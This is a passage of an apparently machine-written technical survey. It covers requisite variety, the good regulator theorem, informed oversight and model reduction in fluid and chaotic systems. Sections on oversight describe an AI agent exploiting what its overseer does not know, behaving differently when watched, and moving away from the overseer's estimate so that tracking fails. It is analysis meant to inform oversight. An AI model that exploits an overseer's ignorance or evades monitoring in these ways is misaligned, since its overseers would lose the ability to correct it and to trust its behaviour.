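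For dx/dt = x − x³, errors grow fastest at x = 0, at rate 1, so the restoration entropy is about 1.44 bits per time unit. The doubling map stretches every small interval equally, so its restoration and topological entropies are both one bit per step. The two entropies differ when a system has regions where errors grow unusually fast but trajectories don't stay long. A channel that is fast enough on average can be too slow in those regions.

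## Theory of what a regulator or overseer must know

An overseer has to follow another system, as a tracker does, and also act on what it learns by approving, correcting or stopping that system. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, has two well-known results about what such a regulator needs. Neither result rules out a weaker overseer, though people often take them to mean that a regulator must be as complex as whatever it regulates.

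### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents the law of requisite variety as a game played on a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Player D picks a row. Player R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

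Ashby considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so the regulator R can't get the same outcome by giving the same response to two different disturbances. With k responses, R can therefore produce any one outcome for at most k disturbances, so the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In Ashby's example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes.

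Suppose eight disturbances warm a room by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 degrees, and a cooler has two settings. One setting must handle at least four of the disturbances, which leave the room at four different temperatures. If the settings remove 0 and 4 degrees, the room can end up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. If they remove 0 and 1 degree, there are still at least four outcomes, but they span at least 6 degrees. The law of requisite variety sets a minimum number of outcomes, but it doesn't determine how far apart they are or whether any of them is acceptable.

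A second version of the law uses *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p, so eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits. With E for the outcome, and the same assumption about columns,

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

where I(D;R) is the information that the response carries about the disturbance. To see why, fix the response. Each disturbance then gives a different outcome, so the outcome is as uncertain as the disturbance. Not knowing the response can only add uncertainty. Two responses carry at most 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely outcomes. A cooler with a hundred settings that picks one at random carries no information about the disturbance, so all 3 bits remain.

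The two versions can differ sharply. If one disturbance occurs 93 percent of the time and the other seven 1 percent each, H(D) is only about 0.56 bits, and the entropy version sets no limit on a two-setting cooler. The cooler can produce the desired temperature in 94 percent of cases, but at least four outcomes are still possible, so it can't guarantee that temperature.

The assumption about columns often fails. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to meet each thrust with a different parry, with a tortoise, whose shell turns many different blows into the same negligible disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a term K for this kind of buffering:

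V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The site rejects a popular stronger version of the law, which requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complex environment.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a fact about the world may overlook effective controllers. The law follows from counting alone, but it gives a firm limit once someone has checked that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

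### Which variety an overseer has to cancel

An overseer can sometimes control an advanced AI agent that can do far more things than the overseer has responses for, although people sometimes argue that Ashby's law rules this out. Suppose an agent can propose 1,000 different payments and the overseer can only approve or block them. Approving leads to 1,000 different outcomes, but blocking always leads to the same one, in which no money moves. A single response is therefore enough to stop every bad payment, although it also stops the useful ones.

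The overseer has to tell good payments from bad to let the useful ones through. If 1,000 payments are equally likely and 125 of them are fraudulent, a correct verdict carries about 0.54 bits, while identifying the exact payment takes about 10. So the quantity the overseer watches may have much less variety than the agent's behavior. The law becomes a serious obstacle if every act needs its own correction. An overseer who had to replace each of 1,000 wrong amounts with a different right one would need 1,000 responses.

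Ashby's law measures how many distinctions a regulator has to make, not how much knowledge it needs to make them correctly. Whether a program contains a hidden flaw is a single bit, but finding the flaw might take months. Both the argument for failure and this reply are inferences from the law, since Ashby's examples are things like thermostats, automatic pilots and animals.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, also point out that a regulator that reacts only to errors can't be perfect, because an error has to occur before it acts. One that detects the cause can in principle prevent the error. In their example, a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat if its blood cools, but its skin usually detects cold air before the blood has cooled at all. An AI overseer who reads an agent's plan has the same advantage over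 one who sees only the damage, provided the plan matches what the agent will do.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper is much stronger than its theorem. In their setup, a system's random state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of Z as low as possible. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R is a function of S.

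Suppose there are three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator produces outcome a. In the third it tosses a coin between an action that leads to a and one that leads to b. Outcome a then has probability 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome Z is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to a in the third state, the entropy would be zero. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so a successful regulator never randomizes between actions with different outcomes. It may randomize between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one action for each state.

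A function of S need not be a model in any ordinary sense. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one fixed angle. This counts as a function of the hole's location, although the angle contains no information about where the hole is. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F.

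The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that the paper did not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, and he offered a guess at the theorem's core. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, credit Baez and John Wentworth with noticing that the proof covers only some good regulators. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objects that the proof lets the regulator see S directly. A regulator that merely copied S to its output would then count as a model of the system.

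### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation X that may reveal only part of S, and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The best action then depends only on the *posterior*, the probability of each possible state given X. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator gains nothing by treating them differently.

Wentworth wasn't sure that this also held for entropy. A regulator can maximize expected utility by choosing the best action for each observation separately, but this doesn't work for entropy. If the outcome is always a after one observation and always b after another, it has zero entropy given either observation, but 1 bit overall if the observations are equally likely. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the entropy version and allows randomness in how S and R produce the outcome.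 The post emphasizes that such theorems concern behavior. A good regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior, but its internal workings may be quite different.

A second result by Wentworth does concern what the regulator stores. The regulator reads X, keeps a summary M, and later receives Y, which determines the task it faces. Wentworth assumes that M is as short as possible without making any decision worse, and that the tasks vary enough for any two different posteriors to call for different decisions in at least one task. M must then encode the posterior and nothing more, because losing any part of it would make some decision worse.

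Suppose a night engineer reads every sensor in a building and leaves a note for the day engineer. One word is enough if the day engineer only has to decide whether to start the boiler, but if questions about any room might come up, the note has to contain everything the sensors revealed about the building's state. By analogy, an overseer with one fixed question could keep far less information about a stronger AI than an overseer who must be ready for any question.

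Control theory has a related but stricter result, the *internal model principle*. It applies to controllers that regulate perfectly and need no further outside information once the error is zero. Under two further conditions, the controller's states must correspond one to one with the states of the source of disturbances. Thobani argues that even this correspondence can be trivial. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring, for example, matches the height of the ground under the wheel, but the spring predicts nothing. Thobani would reserve the word "model" for something that makes predictions an agent can use.

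Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its environment. An agent with state x and an environment with state y change in steps according to deterministic rules, and an observer decides which pairs (x, y) are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable pairs that the two systems never leave once they are in it. For each x, the observer can list the environment states paired with it in this set. The theorem shows that this list works like a consistent belief, in that after every action and sensor reading, the new list contains every state that the old list and the reading still allow.

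For example, suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when on, and the room cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. The heater is on for the next step if the thermometer reads 20 °C or less, and off otherwise. The room has to stay between 19 and 22 °C. The pair "on, 20 °C" leads to "off, 21 °C" and back again, so these two pairs form a suitable set. The observer can describe the heater as believing that the room is at 20 °C when the heater is on and at 21 °C when it is off. A larger set also works, but under that set the observer can describe the heater, when on, as believing only that the room is between 19 and 21 °C.

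The model is therefore partly the observer's choice, and it can be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door but has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. None of these theorems requires a regulator to be as large as the system it regulates, or to simulate that system in full.

### What the agent knows and the overseer does not

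An overseer can make the best use of its own information and still reward the wrong act. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this in 2016 as the *informed oversight* problem. An overseer trains an agent by rewarding its acts, so the agent learns to choose the acts that the overseer rates highest. If the agent knows something that makes an act bad and the overseer doesn't, the overseer may rate that act above a better one. If neither of them knows, the act may still turn out badly, but the agent isn't exploiting the overseer's ignorance. The overseer therefore needs to know what the agent knows about its own acts, but not everything.

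Being more capable than the agent in general does not solve the overseer's problem. An overseer may write better than the agent and still reward a story the agent copied from an obscure book, because the overseer has never seen the book.

Suppose plan A is worth 10 in 95 percent of situations and −100 in the rest, while plan B is always worth 3. The overseer can't tell the situations apart, so it values A at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and always rewards A more than B. The agent can tell them apart, but it learns from the rewards to choose A even when it knows that A will do great harm. An overseer that knew as much as the agent would reward B more in those cases, which would raise the average value from 4.5 to 9.65.

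An overseer's mistakes do more harm when the agent searches for the acts the overseer rates highest. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 acts, of which five are excellent and ten are harmful but look just as good to the overseer. An overseer who misjudges only those ten judges 99 percent of the acts correctly. Yet an agent that picks at random from the 15 top-rated acts will choose a harmful one two times out of three. The overseer's accuracy on a random sample of acts therefore doesn't show how safe the chosen acts will be.

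In 2019 Christiano proposed *ascription universality*, a standard for when an overseer is well enough informed. Suppose we use a reasonable method to read beliefs off an agent's computation and find a 95 percent chance that a program has a hidden flaw, while an overseer that has examined the same computation puts the chance at 30 percent. If learning the agent's figure would make us raise our own estimate above 30 percent, the agent knew something the overseer missed. An overseer meets the standard for a class of computations if, for every question and every reasonable method of reading off beliefs, we would keep the overseer's answer after learning what any computation in the class implies.

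Meeting this standard can take much less work than repeating the agent's computation. An agent might try billions of possibilities before it factors a large number into two smaller ones, but the overseer can check the answer with one multiplication. The overseer needs the relevant conclusions and a sound reason to accept them, but doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts.

Some conclusions have no short check. For example, a neural network trained on millions of examples might predict that a machine part will fail, but offer no step that a person could verify. The definition also depends on which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, which is hard to settle because an observer can attribute a complicated belief to almost anything, even a doorstop. Christiano offered the standard as a goal, without proving that people can meet it with the help of AI assistants.

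### Whether AI agents meet the tracking theorems' assumptions

Informed oversight concerns facts, while the theorems on reduced models and nudging concern distances between trajectories or outputs. None of the works above derives a guarantee about AI oversight from a bound on reduction error. Such a guarantee would require an AI agent to meet the bound's assumptions, and any comparison between informed oversight and these theorems is so far an inference.

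Most of the bounds assume a fixed system. A deployed language model is fixed in one respect, since its weights usually stay constant until its developer updates them. But an agent's behavior may also depend on notes it wrote earlier. An analyst can count the notes as part of the state, which keeps the rules governing the system constant but makes the state much larger. Retraining produces a new system that needs a new bound. Conant and Ashby similarly argue that a regulator needs a changing model if the statistics of the system change.

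Developers know the equations of their networks exactly, unlike engineers modeling a building. But an outside overseer may not have access to those equations, and nobody has equations for all the websites and people an agent deals with. An error certificate also requires the growth limit L, so even complete equations would not be enough.

Stability is also doubtful, because the strongest guarantees require differences to fade over time. When a programming agent rewrites one file instead of another, its later steps build on that choice, so the difference can persist or grow. Similarly, a hidden error never shrank in Titi and Victor's undamped version of the Lorenz system. But two runs that take different steps may still produce equally good programs, so a verdict on the result may be stable.

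An overseer can choose in advance which output to track, such as whether the agent sends data outside the company, but an error bound would then cover only that output. The overseer also needs a measure of error that is small only when the harm is small. Such a measure is easy to find for temperatures but hard to find for text, because two commands that differ by one character can have opposite effects.

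### When the agent reacts to its overseer

The tracking theorems also assume that the full system behaves the same whether or not anyone is tracking it. If an agent reacts only to visible signs of oversight, such as a notice that someone will review its work, an analyst can treat those signs as another input, and a bound then has to cover runs with and without them. A good record from watched runs alone would be weak evidence about unwatched ones.

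If the agent responds to the overseer's estimates or decisions, neither the agent nor the overseer can be predicted alone. Let x be the agent's state and v the overseer's estimate of it. The agent's next move depends on v, and v depends on what the agent has done, so the two form a joint system with state (x, v). Virgo and colleagues define an agent coupled to its environment as one closed system in this way, but applying their definition to an overseer is an inference. A bound proved for the unwatched agent remains correct for that agent, but it need not hold for the watched agent, which follows different equations.

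A one-variable example shows how much this can matter. Let the unwatched agent obey dx/dt = −x, and let the overseer use the same equation plus nudging of strength 4:

dv/dt = −v + 4(x − v)

The error x − v shrinks at rate 5. Now suppose the agent reacts by moving away from the overseer's estimate:

dx/dt = −x + k(x − v)

The error's growth rate becomes k − 5. With k = 3 the error still shrinks, though more slowly. With k = 6 it grows exponentially, even though the overseer has a perfect model of the unwatched agent. If k is negative, the agent moves toward what the overseer expects, and the error shrinks faster than before.

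Some guarantees can survive a limited reaction. Suppose the bound from balanced truncation keeps the error's size below 0.2 times the input's size. Let the agent's reaction act as an extra input that the reduced model also receives, with a size of at most k times the error's size. Then

size of error ≤ 0.2 × (size of u + k × size of error)

where u is the rest of the input. If k is below 5, rearranging gives a new multiplier of 0.2/(1 − 0.2k). For k = 2 it is 0.33 instead of 0.2. For k = 5 or more the argument gives no bound at all. Control engineers call this a *small-gain* argument.

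The theorem of Virgo and colleagues suggests a different guarantee that would not require accurate tracking. It would require finding a set of safe joint states that the agent and overseer never leave. The overseer could then be wrong about much of the agent's state, as the heater's one-bit memory is about the exact temperature. But proving that the pair never leaves the set requires knowing how each system responds to the other, and the theorem applies only to systems without randomness. The small-gain argument requires similar knowledge to establish an upper limit on k. Tests may not reveal that limit if the agent reacts less during testing than in ordinary use.

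## Simulations of non-normal flows: small signals that grow large

The theorems limit how accurate a small model can be, but engineers still have to find a good one. Fluid flow is a hard test for small models because some flows greatly amplify a faint disturbance before it dies away. In simulations of flow between two walls, a model with three variables followed this growth closely, while models that kept over 99 percent of the energy in the same data missed it.

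### A variable with 0.03 percent of the energy

The non-normal system from the first section shows how this can happen:

da/dt = −a + 100b,  db/dt = −2b

If a starts at 0 and b at 1, the solution is

a = 100(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)),  b = e^(−2t)

So *a* reaches its peak of 25 at time ln 2, or about 0.69, and then decays. Fluid dynamicists call this temporary rise in a stable system *transient growth*. It ends by itself, unlike the separation of chaotic trajectories.

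Over the whole run, the energy of a (the integral of its square) is 833. The energy of b is 0.25, about 0.03 percent of the total. An engineer who ranks the variables by energy would therefore drop b. That leaves da/dt = −a with a starting at 0, which predicts that a stays at 0.

Kalur and Hemati (2019), in *Control-oriented model reduction for minimizing transient energy growth in shear flows*, measure transient growth as the largest possible ratio of the energy at any later instant to the starting energy, over all starting states. For the two-variable system, this ratio is about 625, or 25².

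Channel flow has a similar structure. *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (Ilak and Rowley, 2018) uses linearized equations in which motion toward or away from the walls plays the role of b, and the fluid's spin about an axis perpendicular to the walls plays the role of a. The motion drives the spin without being affected by it, and long streaks of faster and slower fluid develop.

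The *Reynolds number* measures a flow's speed and size relative to its viscosity. Linear theory predicts that smooth channel flow is stable up to a Reynolds number of 5,772, but turbulence can start far below that. Kalur and Hemati explain that transient growth can carry a disturbance beyond the range from which the smooth flow recovers. *Extracting dominant dynamics about unsteady base flows* (2025) cites studies of plane Couette flow, in which one wall slides past another. In this flow, the largest transient growth rises with the square of the Reynolds number, so doubling the speed quadruples the growth.

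### Why POD drops the important variable

Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) finds the most energetic patterns in a set of recorded states, called snapshots. It puts the snapshots in the columns of a matrix X and computes the leading eigenvectors of XXᵀ. The first r eigenvectors reproduce the snapshots with the smallest mean squared error possible for r fixed patterns. The usual reduced model then projects the full equations orthogonally onto the top few patterns.

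If the snapshots record a linear system's response to a brief push, XXᵀ approximates the controllability Gramian. POD therefore ignores how strongly each state affects the output, which is the mistake Rahn warned against.

In the two-variable system, the leading POD pattern is (1, 0.01), and it holds 99.98 percent of the energy. The starting state (0, 1) is almost perpendicular to this pattern, so its projection has a length of only 0.01. The one-pattern model starts from this projection and barely changes for over a million time units.

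A similar mismatch occurs in air flowing along a flat plate, where disturbances grow as they drift downstream. Taira, Hemati and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* that the most energetic patterns lie far downstream and barely overlap with the upstream region where the disturbances enter.

### How balanced POD keeps it

*Balanced POD* approximates balanced truncation for systems too large for the exact calculation. It adds runs of the *adjoint equations*, which use Aᵀ in place of A and start from an output. Each run calculates how strongly that output depends on each state variable at an earlier time.

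Suppose the output is a. The adjoint run starts at (1, 0) and reaches (0.5, 25) at time ln 2, about 0.69. So one unit of b now adds 25 to a after that time, while one unit of a adds only 0.5. A single adjoint run gives these sensitivities for every state variable at once, even if there are a hundred thousand.

The engineer collects adjoint snapshots in a second table, Y, and computes the singular values of YᵀX, which approximate the Hankel singular values. The calculation also produces patterns called *balancing modes*, which describe the reduced model's states, and *adjoint modes*, which determine how much of each balancing mode to assign to a given full state. The resulting projection is usually *oblique*, meaning not perpendicular to the space it projects onto.

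For the two-variable system, the leading balancing mode is (1, 0.016), within a third of a degree of the POD pattern. The adjoint mode is (1, 39), which weights b far more than a. The oblique projection therefore turns the starting state (0, 1) into a state with a = 24, whereas the perpendicular projection gives a = 0.01. The one-variable balanced model then decays at a rate of 0.41. It misses the initial climb, because a single decaying variable can't rise first, but it gets the size of the burst roughly right.

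Each output needs its own adjoint run, which is impractical if the output is an entire flow. Ilak and Rowley therefore describe the output with its leading five or ten POD patterns, so they need only five or ten adjoint runs.

### Three variables for a channel flow

Ilak and Rowley simulated linearized channel flow at a Reynolds number of 2,000, using 133,120 state variables. They gave the fluid a brief, localized push in the middle of the channel, in a pattern that repeated along the channel's length and width. The disturbance's energy peaked at time 160 and had fallen to about 1.5 percent of its starting value by time 1,200.

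The first five POD modes, computed from 1,000 snapshots, held 99.72 percent of the energy. The table compares how well different models followed the energy over time.

| Model | Agreement with the full simulation |
|---|---|
| POD modes 1–3 | Poor |
| POD modes 1–9 | Almost the same as modes 1–3 |
| POD modes 1–3 and 10 | Much better, and as good as modes 1–10 |
| POD modes 1–3, 10 and 17 | Better still |
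| Two balanced modes | Reasonable after the early stages |
| Three balanced modes | Very close, except at the very start |

Modes 10 and 17 held 0.025 and 0.0074 percent of the energy. Ilak and Rowley identified a good small set of POD modes only after examining them closely, and they note that the modes that matter are hard to identify in advance. Starting the low-order POD models later, near peak energy, didn't fix them either.

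The first three POD modes and the first three balancing modes spanned almost the same space. Ilak and Rowley conclude that the oblique projection was probably the main reason for the difference in performance, which matches the two-variable calculation.

The balanced model was also more robust to a change in Reynolds number. When Ilak and Rowley raised it to 3,000 without recomputing the modes, the 17-mode POD model became unstable. The model with modes 1–3, 10 and 17 stayed stable but produced large false peaks in energy. The three-mode balanced model remained close to the full simulation.

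Three modes were not enough to reproduce the two peaks in the flow's response to forcing at frequencies near 1 radian per time unit. Reproducing both took ten balanced modes, while POD required 17 and still added false peaks. POD's overall error matched the balanced models' at about 30 modes and eventually fell below it, because the balanced models described the output with only ten patterns, which limited their accuracy.

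A simpler test, with a single wave at a Reynolds number of 1,000, directly checked the theorems. The worst-case error of exact balanced truncation stayed between the lower and upper bounds set by the Hankel values. The smallest POD models had considerably larger errors. An eight-mode POD model followed the energy well but got the timing of the oscillations wrong, which a check of the energy alone would have missed.

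All these simulations used linearized equations. Ilak and Rowley caution that the models may be less valid at higher Reynolds numbers, where nonlinear effects are stronger, and that a real test requires the full nonlinear flow.

Taira and colleagues use a linearized channel flow to show more directly what POD leaves out. They started the flow from the disturbance that grows the most, which reaches its peak energy at time 58. The leading POD modes consist mainly of spin, but much of the starting disturbance is motion toward or away from the walls. The first three POD modes therefore held less than 4 percent of the starting state's energy, and the three-mode model followed the flow poorly. Five POD modes held over 95 percent and gave an accurate model. Balanced POD needed only three modes, because its adjoint modes gave substantial weight to the motion toward and away from the walls.

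Taira and colleagues report that if a linearized flow has transient growth, a controller that estimates the flow's state from sensors and acts on the estimate can never suppress that growth completely. In channel flow, such controllers made the worst-case growth much larger.

### An inclined plate, without adjoint equations

Balanced POD requires adjoint equations, which laboratory experiments don't have and many commercial simulators don't provide. *Reduced order models for control of fluids using the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm* (Ma, Ahuja and Rowley, 2018) proves that for stable linear systems, this older algorithm gives the same reduced model as balanced POD without adjoint equations.

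The *eigensystem realization algorithm* (ERA) needs only the outputs that follow a brief push. It arranges them in a table whose entry in row i and column j is the output after i + j time steps. For a linear system this table equals YᵀX, so the rest of the calculation is the same.

ERA and POD can use the same recording, but only ERA uses the order of the data. In the two-variable system, a record of *a* alone shows that a second variable exists, because *a* rises and then falls, which a single decaying exponential can't do.

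Ma and colleagues tested ERA on simulated two-dimensional flow past a flat plate tilted 25 degrees, at a Reynolds number of 100. The push acted near the plate's leading edge, and the output was the whole velocity field, described by 20 POD patterns. A 16-variable ERA model predicted the leading output accurately throughout the run. A 30-mode POD model did reasonably well but overestimated the response, especially after time 80. A 30-mode model built with substitute adjoint modes, which were computed from forward snapshots, had the same fault.

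For a version with ten output patterns, balanced POD took about 42 hours of processor time and ERA took about 6. Most of the difference came from the adjoint runs. *Projection-free approximate balanced truncation of large unstable systems* (Flinois, Morgans and Schmid, 2018) cites several other comparisons in which balanced models typically needed far fewer modes than POD models for the same accuracy.

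### What typical behavior does not reveal

A small, accurate model existed in each of these cases, but engineers did not find it by ranking patterns by energy alone. They also had to know which faint signals the output responds to, and recordings of typical behavior may not show this.

*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient Covariance* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) points out that autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, often make the same mistake as POD. The paper also shows how little output samples can reveal. Suppose a linear system has 1,000 state variables and its outputs depend on only three directions among them. Two candidate sets of directions can fit the outputs measured from 997 different starting states and still be almost perpendicular to each other. But three adjoint runs from randomly chosen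 combinations of outputs will almost always find the right directions.

An overseer that has learned an AI's ordinary behavior might similarly ignore a faint internal signal that later has a large effect. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved AI agents. Developers can use backpropagation, the adjoint calculation that is standard for training neural networks, to measure how a network's output responds to small changes inside the network. But nobody has adjoint equations for the websites and people that an agent deals with.

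An engineer who doesn't have the adjoint equations can disturb the system deliberately instead. *Data-driven transient growth analysis* (2025) estimates the largest possible growth from simulated or measured runs. The accuracy of the estimate depends especially on the number of starting states. In the two-variable system, runs that all start with b = 0 show only decay, no matter how many there are.

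*Non-Intrusive Balancing for Data-Driven Model Reduction with Oblique Projections* (Padovan, 2026) treats snapshots from a disturbed run as new starting states and uses the outputs that followed them. For a stable linear system, this gives exactly the same projection as balanced truncation if the chosen snapshots span every state that the inputs can reach. Energy is a poor guide to which directions the reduced model should keep, but it is useful for choosing which ones to test. If the engineer can use only a limited number of starting directions and knows nothing about the output's sensitivity, the most energetic directions give the smallest worst-case error.

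Padovan tested the method on several systems, including a nonlinear simulation of flow past a wing with 80 million unknowns. It reduced forecasting error by up to a factor of 100 compared with POD-based models. But the runs begin with disturbances applied through chosen inputs, so a disturbance that enters some other way could still excite a direction the model has dropped.

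## Simulations of chaotic systems: lost trajectories and recoverable statistics

The bursts in the channel flow died away by themselves, but errors in a chaotic system keep growing until they are as large as the motion itself. Even an excellent small model therefore eventually stops following the true trajectory. It may still get the long-run statistics right, such as how fast and how strongly the system vibrates.

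### The prediction horizon

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance. If the error starts at ε₀ and grows as ε₀·e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, it reaches the tolerance at the *prediction horizon*:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / ε₀)

Aguiló (2026), in *Structure-preserving reduced-order models of thin panels in supersonic and hypersonic flow*, applies this formula to a steel panel 0.635 mm thick in a wind tunnel, with air flowing past at nearly twice the speed of sound. The air heats the panel faster than it heats the supporting frame, so the panel buckles and can snap back and forth between two bulged shapes. The reduced model describes this motion with seven vibration patterns. In one simulated run, λ was 349 per second. With a tolerance of half the panel's thickness, the horizons are as follows.

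| Starting error, in panel thicknesses | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 ms |
| 0.00001 | 31 ms |
| 10⁻¹⁶ (rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic) | 104 ms |

Starting a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only 20 ms, or about five vibrations of the panel. The last row is the upper limit for any model of this panel that uses ordinary arithmetic. That limit is uncertain, because other runs under similar conditions gave exponents of 327 and 285. With an exponent of 285, the limit would be 127 ms.

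The formula also assumes that the model's equations are correct. In the simplest case, a steady error r in the equations has the same effect as an extra starting error of r/λ, so measuring the starting state to much better than r/λ gains little. Beyond the horizon, a model can stay on the trajectory only with fresh measurements, as in nudging.

The limit comes from chaos, not the speed of the air. Aguiló used the same method to model a plate in air moving at almost six times the speed of sound, where the plate's motion isn't chaotic. The trained model ran for 65 ms without data from the reference model it was imitating. Its error grew roughly linearly and was 3.67 percent over the whole run.

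### Comparing models after the trajectory is lost

No model can match a single long run, so Aguiló compares many runs by three statistics: the regime (still, periodic or chaotic), the strongest frequency, and the amplitude (the standard deviation of the panel's displacement).

In one wind-tunnel test the panel vibrated at 236 Hz. Thirty runs of a physics-based reference model, each with a slightly different initial push, averaged 237.2 Hz, and thirty runs of a trained version averaged 238.4 Hz. Single runs varied by more than 10 Hz, so one run would have been little use for comparison. As Aguiló acknowledges, the two models' agreement is weak evidence that training learned the dynamics, because the trained version contains forces fitted to the reference model's to within about one part in three million.

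A model can get one statistic right and another wrong. The real panel's motion in that test was periodic, but the models' motion was chaotic. Aguiló attributes this mismatch to uncertain inputs, such as how the heat was distributed, because the models gave the same regimes as an earlier research group's model when they used that group's inputs. In another test, where a shock wave struck the panel, the measured amplitude was 0.943 panel thicknesses. The reference model gave only about 0.06, even though its average shape was about right. The remaining possible cause is that the model keeps the air pressure fixed while the panel bends, but the public data aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

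Statistical comparisons also require many runs. When Aguiló strengthened the aerodynamic forces by 5.4 percent, the frequency in a small set of runs appeared to rise 3 percent for one bulged shape and fall 3 percent for the other. In four sets of 192 runs, the frequency shift was only about half a percent for both shapes, and the amplitude rose by about 2.4 percent.

### What left-out variables do to the rest

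A reduced model usually leaves some variables out, which changes the kind of equation it needs. Take the system

dx/dt = −x + y,  dy/dt = x − 2y

and suppose that the tracker keeps only x. Solving the second equation for y and substituting the result into the first gives

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−2t) y(0)

This equation is exact. The integral is a *memory* term, because earlier values of x affect y, which then affects later values of x. The last term depends on the starting value of y, which the tracker doesn't have. It fades in this example, but in a chaotic system the corresponding term can keep fluctuating. To an observer who sees only x, it looks like random noise, even though the full system is deterministic.

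The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism* extends this calculation to nonlinear systems. It splits the exact equation for the kept variables into a part that depends on their present values, a memory part and a noise-like part. The memory is short if the left-out variables change much faster than the kept ones. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, notes that complex chaotic systems generally lack this clear gap in speed, and that memory is known to be significant in atmospheric and oceanic turbulence.

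A deterministic, memoryless tracker has an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x), which is generally wrong. In the example, if x is 1, y might be 0 or 3, and x would change at a rate of −1 or +2. But f(1) is a single number, so at best it is an average of the possible rates. More training data or a larger neural network would not remove this limit.

The exception is a system in which the kept variables determine the others. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Forecasting of Chaotic Dynamics on Inertial Manifolds*, Liu, Axås and Haller (2024) look for a low-dimensional curved surface that contains all of a system's long-run motion. A position on the surface fixes the full state, so the reduced equation needs neither memory nor noise. Their models followed chaotic trajectories accurately for a few Lyapunov times and reproduced the largest Lyapunov exponents and the probability distributions. One model,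 trained on data from a buckling beam without shaking, predicted the beam's chaotic response to periodic shaking. The surface needs more dimensions than the set of states it contains, which limits how small such a model can be.

### Why squared error favors a flat forecast

Developers often train a model by running it for many steps and minimizing its mean squared distance from a recorded trajectory. Brolly proves that this discourages realistic variation. Let x be the kept variables at the start, u their true values after m steps, and v the model's prediction. Then

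average of |v − u|² = average of |mean(v) − mean(u)|² + spread of v + spread of u

The means and variances cover all the outcomes that are possible once x is known, averaged over starting states. No term links v to u, because the model's random numbers are independent of the hidden variables. Training can't change the variance of u, so it can reduce the error only by moving the model's mean toward the true mean or by shrinking the model's variance.

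Far beyond the prediction horizon, x gives almost no information about u. Suppose u is then equally likely to be +1 or −1. A model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1. A model that picks +1 or −1 with equal probability matches the distribution of u, but it is off by 2 half the time, so its mean squared error is 2. The constant model therefore scores better on squared error, even though it never predicts a value that u can take.

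A deterministic model has no spread once x is fixed, but the term with the two means has the same effect. At long lead times the true mean is the long-run average, so any forecast that departs from that average adds to the error. Training can't flatten only the late steps, because the model uses the same weights at every step, and Brolly argues that the resulting compromise damps the motion throughout. The problem arises with any error measure that compares one forecast with one outcome, even with an added penalty for the wrong amount of fine detail.

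The remedy is to score a whole set of forecasts. The *energy score* is the average distance between forecast and outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent forecasts. Lower scores are better. In the example, always predicting 0 scores 1, while picking +1 or −1 at random scores 1 − ½ = ½. The energy score is *strictly proper*, meaning only the correct probabilities get the best expected score. Brolly proves that, under some technical conditions, models score better at long lead times if their forecasts have the system's true long-run distribution.

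### A century of simulated turbulence

Brolly tested these ideas on a simulation of ocean-like turbulence in a square 1,000 km across. The full model used a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 points in each of two layers, and the reduced model used 64 × 64. A neural network computed a correction for the missing detail from the coarse state. The deterministic version always gave the same correction for the same state. The stochastic version also received random numbers, and Brolly trained it with the energy score. The two networks were identical apart from the random input, so network size can't explain the difference in their results.

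Brolly trained each network on 100 years of simulated data, varying the training window from a single two-hour step to several weeks, and ran each corrected model for 100 years. The error in the table is the average squared logarithm of the ratio of the model's energy to the true energy at each scale of motion, so zero is a perfect match.

| Correction | Behavior in the 100-year run | Energy error |
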